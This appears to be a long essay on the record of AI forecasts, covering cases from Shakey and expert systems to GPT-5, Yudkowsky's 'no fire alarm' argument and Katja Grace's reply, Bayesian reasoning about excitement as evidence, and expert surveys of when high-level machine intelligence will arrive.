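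Darrach had watched Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, receive a typed order to push a block off a platform. The platform was too high for the robot to drive onto, so it found a ramp elsewhere in the room, pushed the ramp into place, drove up and pushed the block off. No earlier robot had combined seeing, planning and moving like this. Shakey's builders told Darrach that with the right equipment it could explore the moon for months on its own.

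Darrach's own article contained enough evidence to test the bigger forecast. If a machine was going to read Shakespeare in three years, it should already have been able to read a newspaper, at least badly. But Shakey understood about 100 words of written English, no program could learn by reading a book, and computers struggled to tell spoken words from noise. Minsky and Papert were about to spend two years trying to get a computer to understand nursery rhymes.

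Shakey's funding ended in 1972. By then its builders had invented a shortest-path search method that route-planning software still uses, so the project was very productive even though it fell short of the forecast.

Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI and published his report in 1973. Most of the claims he examined came from the researchers themselves, who had shown programs that solved puzzles and planned movements in small, simplified worlds and hoped to scale them up. Lighthill's main objection was the combinatorial explosion. If a robot has ten possible actions at each step, there are a thousand possible three-step plans and a trillion possible twelve-step plans. Researchers could easily test for this problem by doubling the length of a puzzle and timing the program again. Heuristics could rule out many of the useless plans, but in 1973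 nobody had heuristics good enough for everyday problems.

British universities lost most of their AI funding, and American military sponsors also became stricter. People now call the rest of the decade the first AI winter, a period when money and interest leave the field. Lighthill had identified a real obstacle, but he could not know how far faster computers and methods that learn from data would reduce it.

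### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

The phrase "AI winter" dates from a conference panel in 1984, during a boom. Roger Schank and John McDermott, who had lived through the AI downturn of the 1970s, warned that enthusiasm was out of control. They expected pessimism to spread from researchers to the press and then to funders.

The boom was in expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of if-then rules collected from human specialists. Their sellers claimed that a company could put its best people's judgement into software. Some systems did earn money. McDermott himself had built one that worked out which parts belonged in each order at the computer maker DEC. Another standard success story was Prospector, a program for geologists that had reportedly discovered a molybdenum deposit. According to Processed World's *Mind Games*, *Fortune* magazine investigated and found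 that people had made the initial discovery and that Prospector then located more ore.

A buyer could have checked that by asking who had drilled there first. The more general test was to give a system cases its rules did not cover. An expert system applies whichever rule matches, even when a human specialist would notice that the case is strange. Companies discovered this after buying the systems, when they also learned how much it cost to keep thousands of rules up to date. The market for the special computers that ran many of these programs collapsed in 1987.

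Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started its Fifth Generation project in 1982. Its planners wanted to build computers within ten years that would reason from stored knowledge, converse in ordinary language and translate. They began with some small programs in a language based on formal logic, and a plan to run such programs on many processors at once. Speed was mostly not what was missing, which they could have checked by trying the language goals on existing machines, even if the programs ran slowly. When the project ended in 1992, its engineers had built fast parallel computers, but the computers could not hold a conversation. The United States and Britain had responded to the project by starting large programmes of their own, the kind of race that van Lente describes.

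The second winter lasted through much of the 1990s. Ben Goertzel, who helped spread the term AGI, told Musser that if you talked then about building thinking machines, "people thought you were a nutcase".

### Driverless cars

Sergey Brin of Google said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to ride in self-driving cars within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

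Google showed cars that drove long distances on public roads with an employee ready to take over. In 2016, Tesla released a video of a car driving itself, with a caption saying the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. A Tesla engineer later testified that the team had mapped the route beforehand, that drivers had taken over during test runs, and that a car had hit a fence while trying to park.

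To judge the self-driving cars, outsiders needed to know how far they drove between human interventions and who chose the roads, and a video cannot show either. California already required companies that tested there to report the distance. The strictest test was to remove the employee from the car and let members of the public choose the destination.

Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened such a service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020, three years after Brin's date. In 2026 Waymo sells rides with nobody at the wheel in several American cities. Its cars keep to areas the company has prepared for, and remote staff can advise a car that is stuck. Tesla began a small paid service in Austin in 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat. The forecasts were therefore a few years too early about when the technology would work somewhere, and they are still wrong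 about how soon most people would use it.

### GPT-4, Q* and GPT-5

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They suggested that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early and incomplete version of AGI. They had spent months testing an unreleased version on problems they invented, such as drawing a unicorn in a programming language for diagrams, writing a proof in verse, and guessing what a person in a story believed. They also described failures, especially in planning, and conceded that their method was subjective.

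Outsiders could not repeat the work because they had a different version of the model, but they could compare how the public version did on old and new problems. Within days the programmer Horace He reported that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy coding-contest problems that were old enough to be in its training data, and none of ten recent ones. This showed that a success could come from memory, though it did not make the unicorn less impressive. Musser recounts that later in 2023 Norvig, who had extrapolated the chess ratings well, joined Agüera y Arcas in declaring that AGI had already arrived.

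GPT-4 became widely used, and the range of its abilities was as new as Bubeck's team thought. Readers who took the paper's title to mean that full AGI would follow within a year or two were extrapolating from a collection of examples, not a measured trend.

In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, Reuters reported that staff had written to the board about a powerful discovery. Some at the company reportedly thought the project, called Q*, might be a breakthrough towards AGI. Other outlets quoted people who denied that the board had received any such letter. The only ability Reuters described was solving mathematics at the level of schoolchildren. By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4 already scored 92 percent on a standard set of school word problems, so the ability described was not new. Any advance would have been in the method,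 which nobody outside the company could examine.

The rumour had some basis. Reuters later reported that Q* had become a project called Strawberry, and in September 2024 OpenAI released the project's first model, o1, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 83 percent of the problems on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13 percent for its predecessor. People who reacted to the leak in 2023 were right that OpenAI had something important, ten months before they could check, though any who concluded that it was AGI were wrong.

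GPT-5 disappointed users as soon as it was released in August 2025. Altman had compared using it to talking with an expert with a doctorate, and he posted a picture of the Death Star the evening before the release. Users found mistakes in simple tasks and demanded that OpenAI bring back an older model with a warmer tone. Commentators wrote that progress had stalled.

In April, METR had measured a time horizon of about an hour and a half for OpenAI's o3, at a 50 percent success rate. The trend was a doubling every seven months, so a model released in August should have reached a little over two hours. METR's measurement of the new model, available on the day of its release, was about two and a quarter hours, almost exactly on trend.

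GPT-5 disappointed people partly because most of its improvement over GPT-4 had already reached them through o1 and o3. METR's tasks are mainly in software, so a system can stay on that trend while improving very little elsewhere. But the mood that week was no better a guide to AGI than the picture of the Death Star. Anyone who lengthened their estimate of the time to AGI because of it was responding to the gap between GPT-5 and its advertising.

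### What came true late

Several of these predictions did come true, and others are still open. The delay depends on how clearly the forecaster said what would count.

| Prediction | Due | Outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer becomes world chess champion (Simon and Newell) | 1967 | Deep Blue beat the champion in a match, though not for the title, in 1997 | 30 years |
| Chess programs beat masters (Darrach) | 1974–75 | A program earned a master's rating in 1983 | 8 or 9 years |
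| Machine translation in important fields (Dostert) | 1957–59 | Rough but usable translation of ordinary text, late 1990s | About 40 years |
| Machines can do any work a man can (Simon) | 1985 | Not achieved | 41 years so far |
| General intelligence of an average person (attributed to Minsky) | 1973–78 | In dispute | At least 45 years, if it has happened |
| Public can ride in driverless cars (Brin) | 2017 | One area of Phoenix, 2020 | 3 years |

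Most narrow predictions with a clear test eventually came true, but the delays were long enough to ruin plans that relied on them. The delays also varied too much for anyone to correct a new forecast by adding a standard number of years.

These cases also can't be used to estimate a false alarm rate. They are famous because they went wrong, and historians rarely write about modest forecasts that came true on time. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tried to count predictions more systematically. The famous cases are more useful for showing how the mistakes happen.

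### The recurring faults

The most common mistake is to assume that success in a toy domain will carry over to the full problem. People make it easily because difficulty often grows much faster than size. The 1954 dictionary allowed at most two English meanings for each Russian word, so a ten-word sentence had up to 1,024 possible readings. With four meanings per word, which is modest for a real dictionary, the same sentence has up to about a million. A program that handles the first case may need a different method for the second, and a bigger computer running the same rules won't provide one. Observers therefore need results at two or three sizes, because results at a single size can't show how fast performance falls.

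Hand-picked demonstrations mislead even when every example is real. Suppose a system succeeds at one task in ten, and its developers try forty tasks and show the four that worked. The audience sees four successes out of four. A few tasks chosen by someone else would reveal the low success rate, because such a system has only a one in ten thousand chance of passing four in a row. The same applies to the Tesla video and to the examples in *Sparks*, although Bubeck and colleagues also printed failures.

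Developers also tend to leave the hard part to the end, which makes early progress look faster than it is. Suppose a driverless car needs rescuing once every 1,000 miles. Passengers could ride in it for weeks and think it finished. American drivers have a police-reported crash about once every 500,000 miles. If each rescue prevented a crash, the car would have to become 500 times more reliable to match them, which takes nine doublings. Going from a failure every mile to one every 1,000 miles took ten doublings, so the car that seems finished is only about halfway to matching human drivers.

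Critics also make a mistake when they treat the failure of one method as the failure of the whole field. ALPAC's members did not do this. They wrote that a sudden success was very unlikely but that nobody could rule it out, and they printed a letter from Victor Yngve of MIT, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would come one day but said nobody knew when. But the public and most funders heard only that machine translation was hopeless.

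## When experts saw little coming, and the argument that no clear warning will arrive

The members of ALPAC at least allowed that success might come suddenly. Other experts have put an advance decades away, or called it impossible, shortly before it happened. Four such cases come up often in arguments about AGI. In most of them, the expert was more hesitant or made a narrower claim than people now say.

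### Flight, fission and Go

In August 1901 Wilbur Wright came home discouraged from his glider tests in North Carolina. The new glider produced far less lift than he and his brother Orville had calculated from published tables, and it sometimes swung the wrong way in a turn. He told Orville that men would not fly for fifty years. The brothers made their first powered flights in December 1903.

The story depends on Wilbur's own memory. He told it in a speech in Paris in November 1908, and in another account he recalled saying that people would not fly in his lifetime. He said in Paris that the mistake had made him give up predictions, but ten months earlier, in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, he had stood by a forecast that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem of flight independently. He reminded Chanute, an engineer and friend, that two years before, three aviation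 pioneers had predicted that someone in France would outdo the Wrights within three months. The three were too optimistic, but five years was probably too long, since Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel in July 1909, though French builders had by then learned a good deal from the Wrights.

Wilbur's pessimism in 1901 was reasonable for a few months. That autumn the brothers built a wind tunnel, tested some 200 small wings and replaced the published figures with their own. By the end of 1902 they had a glider they could steer and mainly lacked an engine and propellers.

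The physicist Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, was contradicting real hype about atomic energy. New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest* recounts that after his colleagues split the atom in 1932, a newspaper announced that the electrical power available to mankind might be multiplied 160 times. Rutherford opened a discussion on splitting the atom at a scientific meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933. Two days later, the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) reported under the heading "A theory exploded" that experiments had shown that the hope of releasing atomic energy was moonshine.

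Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) quotes the fuller report in *The Times* of London. Rutherford was talking about experiments in which physicists fired protons at atoms. A single hit could release more energy than the proton had carried, but most protons missed, so on average the experimenter lost energy. He was right about those experiments but wrong to extend the point to anyone who looked for power in the transformation of atoms. A chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others, does not need a fresh proton for every atom. Leo Szilard, a physicist who read the report in *The Times*, thought of this within weeks. Nobody knew which element would work until chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938.

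The third case, from early 1939, comes from Szilard's memoirs. He sent the physicist Isidor Rabi to warn Enrico Fermi that uranium might sustain a chain reaction. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" When Rabi pressed him, he said there was a remote possibility, perhaps ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent is not remote if you may die of it. Retellings turn this into 90 percent confidence that a chain reaction was impossible. That is the same estimate, but events given a ten percent chance should happen about one time in ten, and Fermi didn't act as if he had dismissed the idea. Within weeks he was measuring whether splitting uranium released enough neutrons. He ran the first chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942, under wartime secrecy.

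The most recent case is the board game Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom's program had just beaten a professional who gave it a four-stone head start. Coulom told *Wired* that a win over a top player without a head start was maybe ten years away, though he added that he did not like to make predictions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also wrote that year that such a win might take about a decade if programs kept gaining roughly one rank a year. In October 2015 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion 5–0, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1.

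A sign had come in December 2014, when a group that included DeepMind researchers reported a neural network that picked the same move as an expert in 55 percent of positions. Without looking ahead, the network won 97 percent of its games against an established program. Anyone who read that paper had good reason to shorten the estimate ten months before the first AlphaGo match, but most people who followed Go had not read it.

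### The argument that there is no fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, used the stories about flight and fission in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He was arguing against people who planned to start work on AI safety once AGI was clearly near. He argued that nothing short of a working AGI would ever convince everyone that it was near.

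He first argues that a fire alarm mainly makes it socially safe to act. Most alarms are false, so smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than a ringing bell. But people find it easier to leave when a bell rings, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it and nobody looks foolish for going.

His evidence is an experiment in Latane and Darley (1968), *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, which let white smoke into a small room through a vent while students filled in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent went to report the smoke. Of those who sat with two actors told to ignore it, 10 percent did. When all three people in the room were real participants, nobody reported the smoke in five of the eight groups. If each of the three had acted as people did alone, that would have happened in under 2 percent of groups (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25).

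Students who stayed in the room later said they thought the smoke was steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Two guessed it was a truth gas. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Each person looks at the others to see whether to worry, and sees them keeping calm while they do the same.

The groups were small (the 10 percent is one student out of ten), but later research supports the general effect, within limits. A textbook chapter from CNM, a New Mexico college, describes a 2011 review of more than 105 studies with over 7,500 participants. People helped less when others were present, but the difference was smaller when the emergency was obvious. The podcast Skeptoid cites a study of videos of real fights, where bystanders usually stepped in and a larger crowd made it more likely that somebody would. These limits fit Yudkowsky's argument fairly well, because he thinks the signs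 of AGI will never be obvious.

His next premise is that progress depends on what the best-informed people know, while most forecasts come from people with average knowledge. By late 1942 Fermi knew that a chain reaction was close. A good physicist outside the project could still have thought it was fifty years away, and nothing in his own work would have shown him otherwise. This is the strongest part of the essay, but it implies that someone does see the breakthrough coming, so the argument is about everyone else.

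Yudkowsky then claims that researchers judge how far away AGI is by how hard their work feels with today's tools. He had asked on Twitter how many years back one would have to go for a single graduate student today to match, in a week, anything the whole field could do with neural networks at the time. The most common answer was five years. A researcher who has spent months getting a system to work will think AGI is very far off, but in five years the same job may take an afternoon. Rutherford, who had to bombard atoms to split them, was judging in the same way.

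Yudkowsky also doubted that the experts had worked out any forecast. At a conference where most of a panel agreed that AGI was far away, he asked them for the least impressive thing they were sure nobody could do within two years. After a silence he got two tentative answers: a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking them, and a score of 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. The best programs then scored between 50 and 60 percent. They reached about 90 percent in mid-2019, some months after the two years were up, so that prediction was narrowly right. Yudkowsky still had a fair point that experts who can barely say what is impossible within two years should not be confident about what is impossible within twenty.

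His last premise is that every sign will stay open to argument, because people can always say that something impressive a machine did was easier than it looked. He reported that prominent researchers had said they would be convinced AGI was close if they could see how to build it, if their own work no longer felt difficult, or if they were struck by how intelligent the machine seemed. He thought that by the time most researchers experience any of these, AGI will already exist or be very close.

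### Waiting for a one

A 20-sided die shows why an expert can be wrong by decades without having reasoned badly. Suppose you roll it until a 1 comes up, and let E be the expected number of rolls. You always make one roll, and 19 times out of 20 you are then back where you started, so E = 1 + (19/20)E, which gives E = 20. Because earlier rolls don't affect later ones, the expected wait is still 20 rolls after a hundred failures, and even just before the roll that produces the 1.

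Suppose an invention needs one missing idea, and each year there is a 2 percent chance that someone finds it. The right forecast is an average wait of fifty years, and it stays right every year until someone finds the idea. The chance that this happens within two years is about 4 percent (1 − 0.98²). If a hundred experts made this forecast about a hundred different inventions, about four of them would look foolish within two years, and those four are the ones histories would record. So Wilbur Wright's remark alone can't show that he judged badly, or that experts in general are too pessimistic.

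If nobody knows whether the die has 20 sides or 200, and both are equally likely, the expected wait for a 1 starts at 110 rolls. After 40 rolls without a 1, the 200-sided die is much more likely, and the expected wait has risen to about 176 more rolls. A sensible observer therefore becomes more pessimistic with every failure, right up to the success. Szilard went through something like this. He searched for years for an element that would sustain a chain reaction, and in December 1938, the same week that the chemists in Berlin reported splitting uranium, he wrote to the British Admiralty that it need not keep his secret patent on the idea.

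The die is a good model when everything depends on a discovery and failed attempts reveal little about how close it is, but a bad one when progress accumulates and someone measures it. Fermi's team built a series of test piles of uranium and graphite and calculated for each how many new fissions an average fission would cause in a pile of unlimited size. A chain reaction needs more than one. The figure rose from 0.87 in 1941 to above 1 in the summer of 1942, as the team obtained purer materials. People who saw these numbers had months of warning. Chess ratings were a similar series, open to everyone, which is why Russell and Norvig could forecast the year a program would beat the champion.

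A measured trend can still mislead. Go programs also had ratings, and Bostrom used their steady gain of a rank a year to estimate that they might beat the world champion in about a decade. Neural networks then sped up progress. The trend was good evidence of how soon the old methods would reach that level, but it could not rule out a better method.

AI research in 2026 is partly like the test piles and partly like the die. It is like the test piles in that METR's time horizons form a measured series, so AI's ability to do longer software tasks need not come as a surprise. It is like the die in that learning a job over months may need an idea that nobody has had, and there is no comparable series for that. If AGI needs three such ideas, each with a 5 percent chance of turning up in a year, and researchers can look for only one at a time, the expected wait is 60 years at first, 40 after the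 first idea and 20 after the second. But an observer could tell that the wait was shortening this way only if they knew that three ideas were needed, and Yudkowsky's point was that after each breakthrough nobody knows how many more are needed.

### Grace's reply

In *Beyond fire alarms*, Katja Grace (2021), founder of the research group AI Impacts, agreed with about half of Yudkowsky's essay. She too thought fear of looking silly can keep people quiet, and she didn't expect a fire alarm for AGI. But she disagreed that the lack of one matters, because fires hardly have alarms of that kind either.

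People often ignore real fire alarms. Grace describes a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment in which an alarm also rang, and the person sitting with actors still did not leave. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, then left quickly when a person in a safety vest told them to. She thinks that when alarms do work, it is partly because they wake sleeping people and are unbearably loud, and partly because somebody in authority at a school or dormitory will be angry with those who stay. An alarm also gives nervous people a reason they can cite for leaving, other than their own nerves.

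Grace also questions whether embarrassment explains the experiments. In an earlier study by the same psychologists, students talked over an intercom from separate rooms and heard one of the others apparently have a seizure. They couldn't see each other, so they didn't have to look calm. CNM reports that 85 percent of those who thought they alone had heard the seizure went for help, compared with 31 percent of those who thought four others had heard it too. The students may have expected someone else to go. If researchers keep quiet about AGI for the same reason, making the subject respectable won't be enough to get them to act.

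Her other argument is that the world has taken many risks seriously without a moment that convinced everyone. A few biologists worried about experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and despite colleagues' objections, their concern led to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where participants agreed on precautions. An American scientific report in 1976 supported the theory that certain gases were destroying the ozone layer, and bans on some uses followed. She also mentions climate change and Covid, though she says she knows some of these cases only slightly. A risk can also get attention without people acting on it in time. The ozone case somewhat supports Yudkowsky too, because something close to a clear alarm came before the main treaty. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the treaty to cut the gases two years later.

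According to Grace, a group usually reacts to signs of a fire gradually. One person asks whether anyone can smell something, a second thinks it might be smoke, and a third gets up to look. Each remark makes the next less embarrassing, and the first person to leave makes it easier for the others to follow. In AI, a researcher who would feel silly saying "I'm frightened" can say "have you seen what this program does?" Partial signals can therefore add up, although the group may still move too slowly.

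She adds that people build fire alarms and decide in advance, while in no danger, how much smoke should set them off, and that a society could do the same for AI. Yudkowsky had written that nobody had given a real account of what an alarm for AGI would be. *AI fire alarm scenarios* later tried to give one, defining an alarm as roughly anything that makes 90 percent of AI researchers sound more worried than Brian Christian, who wrote a popular book on AI alignment. It attached probabilities to various scenarios but described them as guesses, so it answers Yudkowsky only in part. A definition like this also measures how worried researchers are, which may not match the actual danger.

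### The essay's predictions in 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky sketched what the last years or months before AGI might look like. Sceptics would still point out that no AI was writing computer science papers or holding a truly sensible conversation. The heads of major AI research groups would still publish articles against worrying about the end of the world. He called part of the sketch implausibly specific, so errors in the details should not count heavily against him, but the details can be checked.

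The sceptics' point about papers stopped being true in 2025. The Tokyo company Sakana AI had its system write three papers and, with the organisers' permission, submitted them to a workshop at a leading machine learning conference. Reviewers scored one high enough for acceptance, and the company withdrew it as agreed. Workshops are much easier to get into than the main conference, and Sakana judged that none of the three met the main conference's standard. In October 2025, researchers at Stanford held an online conference where the main author of every paper had to be an AI system.

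Programs also got better at conversation. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges chatted for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a character, the judges picked it as the human 73 percent of the time. Five minutes of small talk is a weak test of whether a program is "truly sensible", but in 2017 no program came near passing it. If AGI is now close, the years leading up to it do not look like the sketch, and if it isn't, the sketch may have described a period that was already ending.

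Yudkowsky was most clearly wrong about the heads of the laboratories. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. Yudkowsky had expected leading researchers to keep presenting themselves as sober sceptics, because that earned respect in 2017, and he did not foresee that companies would have a reason to say the opposite.

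He conceded that it might become socially acceptable to say AGI was ten or fifteen years away very shortly before the end, but he expected people to keep disagreeing even then. People at the AI companies can now talk freely about imminent AGI, and there is still no agreement. The subject became respectable gradually, much as Grace described. According to *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, some people saw ChatGPT's release as a partial alarm because it made the public aware of AI and was followed by much more attention to safety. The embarrassment has lasted longer in universities, where the PhD student who spoke to Field and colleagues in 2025 worried about looking like a crackpot.

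Yudkowsky's central prediction, that people would keep disputing the signs of AGI, has held up. AI systems have passed many of the markers that people once proposed, and few observers took this as proof that AGI was near. Even OpenAI's suggestion in September 2026 that AGI may have arrived has not ended the argument. But the prediction's success is weak evidence that AGI is close, because people would also dispute the signs if it were fifty years away, and they disagree about what the term means.

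## How far excitement, surveys and forecasts should move an estimate

Disputes about the signs of AGI don't show how near it is. Excitement among researchers is a slightly better guide because it is probably more common when AGI is near, although past waves of excitement show that it is common at other times too. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives a way to calculate how much a sign like this should change an estimate.

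### Odds and likelihood ratios

The rule is simplest with odds. If an event has a 10 percent chance of happening, the odds are 1 to 9, or 1/9. After seeing a sign, multiply the odds by the sign's likelihood ratio, which is its hit rate divided by its false alarm rate:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose you think there is a 10 percent chance of AGI within five years, and then you notice that researchers have become excited. If excitement appears in 90 percent of cases when AGI is that near and in 50 percent of cases when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. Your odds rise from 1/9 to 1/9 × 1.8 = 0.2, which is a probability of 16.7 percent.

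Counting cases gives the same answer. In 1,000 situations like this one, AGI is near in 100, and researchers are excited in 90 of those. AGI is not near in the other 900, and researchers are excited in 450 of those. Researchers are therefore excited in 540 situations, and AGI is near in only 90 of them.

A sign that appears before 90 percent of arrivals moves the estimate no further than this because its false alarm rate is high. If it appeared in only 10 percent of cases where AGI does not arrive, its likelihood ratio would be 9, and it would raise the estimate from 10 percent to 50 percent.

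Calm among researchers should also move the estimate. With the same figures, researchers stay calm in 10 percent of cases where AGI is near and 50 percent of cases where it isn't, a ratio of 0.2, so calm lowers the estimate from 10 percent to about 2 percent. Yudkowsky would reject those figures because he thinks most researchers may notice nothing until very late. If researchers get excited in 60 percent of cases where AGI is near, and still in 50 percent of the others, calm lowers the estimate only to about 8 percent and excitement raises it only to about 12 percent.

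### How little history fixes the numbers

The 90 and 50 percent are assumptions, and history roughly supports only the 50 percent, the false alarm rate. We can estimate that rate as the share of years in which researchers were excited during a period when AGI was certainly not within five years. In the sixty years after the Dartmouth conference of 1956, excitement ran high until about 1973 and again from about 1980 to 1987, which is 24 years out of 60, or 40 percent. Including the enthusiasm for neural networks and driverless cars after 2012 brings the share closer to 50 percent.

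Nobody can measure the hit rate before people agree that AGI has arrived, and even then there would be only one case. We can still limit how far excitement should raise an estimate, because a hit rate can't exceed 100 percent. With a false alarm rate of 50 percent, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 2, so excitement alone can't raise an estimate from 10 percent to more than about 18 percent. The ratio could also be lower. If researchers are just as excited in ordinary times as before AGI, it is 1, and their excitement shouldn't change the estimate at all.

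Another approach uses neither rate, only how often AGI has followed a wave of excitement. For events with a short record, Laplace's rule of succession says that if something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it happens next time is (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). With three past waves and no AGI, the rule gives a 1/5, or 20 percent, chance that AGI follows the next wave.

Most of that 20 percent comes from the rule's starting assumption that every success rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. Before the first wave, the rule would have given AGI a 50 percent chance, which is very generous for a machine that nobody knew how to build. Another common starting assumption gives 12.5 percent after three waves. The number of past waves is also debatable, and counting two gives 25 percent, while counting five gives 14 percent. Laplace's rule also treats the waves as repeated trials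 of the same thing, though researchers in 2026 are excited about very different machines from Shakey. Three failures are a good reason not to be confident that AGI will follow the present wave, but they don't show whether the chance is 10 percent or 25 percent.

### Ten people and one demonstration

An observer can apply Bayes' rule again for each new sign, provided that the signs are independent both among the cases when AGI is near and among the cases when it is not. Within each group, one person's excitement must not make another's more likely.

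Ten independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.8, multiply to 1.8¹⁰, or about 357, which would raise an estimate from 10 percent to 97.5 percent. If ten people are reacting to one demonstration, the combined ratio is still about 1.8, because a misleading demonstration misleads all ten, and the estimate rises only to 16.7 percent. If five of them saw one demonstration and five saw a separate one, the ratio is 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24 and the estimate rises to 26 percent. The number of demonstrations therefore matters far more than the number of people. In an information cascade, where people copy one another, additional people add almost no evidence.

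The same problem affects whole methods of forecasting. Sarma and colleagues describe expert surveys, prediction platforms and models based on computing power as independent approaches, and think the signal is stronger because all three have moved towards earlier dates. The methods do differ, in that a survey collects opinions while a computing model estimates how much processing power AGI would need and when someone could afford it. But the people who answer surveys, forecast on platforms and choose the models' assumptions have all used the same chatbots and seen the same charts.

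Individual forecasters seem to move together. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, a 2026 forum post, tracked the dates published by well-known forecasters. During 2025, only one of them, Benjamin Todd, moved his date earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier. Shared news is the simplest explanation, though some of them may have reached the same conclusion separately. Agreement among the three methods is therefore stronger evidence than any one method alone, but probably much weaker than agreement among three independent methods.

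### What researchers say when asked for a date

Surveys give dates rather than a general mood, and they include people who never talk to journalists. AI Impacts surveyed researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost identical questions. According to its *FAQ*, staff write individually to everyone they can reach who has recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They pay participants, don't mention risk in the invitation, and test the questions on people who think aloud as they answer.

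*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, about 15 percent of those invited. One question asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible, even if nobody adopted it, and told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. The combined answers of 1,714 people gave HLMI a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. A year earlier, the 50 percent date had been 2060. Another question asked about the full automation of labour, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. For the 774 researchers who answered it, the 50 percent date was 2116.

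AI Impacts published its latest survey in September 2026, but researchers answered it in December 2024, after the release of OpenAI's o1 and before GPT-5. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main figures. Of 19,874 people invited, 1,580 gave usable answers. Their 50 percent date was 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for all occupations. The survey team thinks the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences used to find participants.

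The Forecasting Research Institute instead asks a standing panel of experts. Under its definition, AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, gave a median date of 2047.

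The 2050 date is easy to misread, because it assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80 percent gives a 40 percent chance by 2050 and a 20 percent chance by 2039. The overall chance reaches 50 percent only in the late 2050s. (This treats the median answers to two questions as if one person had given them, so it is approximate.)

The table below adds a 2019 survey that used a looser definition, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022). The 2026 row is from the Forecasting Research Institute, and the rest are from AI Impacts.

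| Asked | Sample | What machines must do | 50 percent date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 conference authors | Every task, better and more cheaply (HLMI) | 2061 |
| 2019 | 296 conference authors | Over 90 percent of economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid person | 2060 |
| 2022 | 738 conference authors | HLMI | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 authors | HLMI | 2047 |
| 2023 | The same survey | Every occupation | 2116 |
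| 2024 | 1,580 authors | HLMI | 2042 |
| 2024 | The same survey | Every occupation | 2098 |
| 2026 | Expert panel | Nearly all non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |

The last row is surprising because the panel gave a later date than the 2024 researchers for a target that looks easier to reach than HLMI. The panel's target excludes physical work and allows the machines to cost more than people. The panel also answered well over a year later, after AI had improved a great deal. Either its members are more cautious or how the question is asked makes a large difference.

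Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave HLMI a 10 percent chance by 2027, similar to the 10 percent chance within five years in the example above. But a reader who takes a starting estimate from a survey of excited researchers, and then raises it because researchers are excited, counts the same evidence twice.

### How wording moves the date by decades

AI Impacts tests the effect of wording by randomly giving people different versions of a question. One group estimates how many years it will take for HLMI to have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of existing. The other group estimates the probability that HLMI will exist by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead.

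Asking people for dates at fixed probabilities should produce the same curve as asking them for probabilities at fixed dates. In 2023, people given fixed probabilities put the 50 percent date 17 years away, and people given fixed dates put it 34 years away. Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in 2019, when fixed probabilities made the forecasts 57 percent shorter. Nobody knows which version is more accurate. The gap may arise because a list running to 50 years makes a distant date seem normal, while people who have to supply a number of years pick the first round number that seems reasonable.

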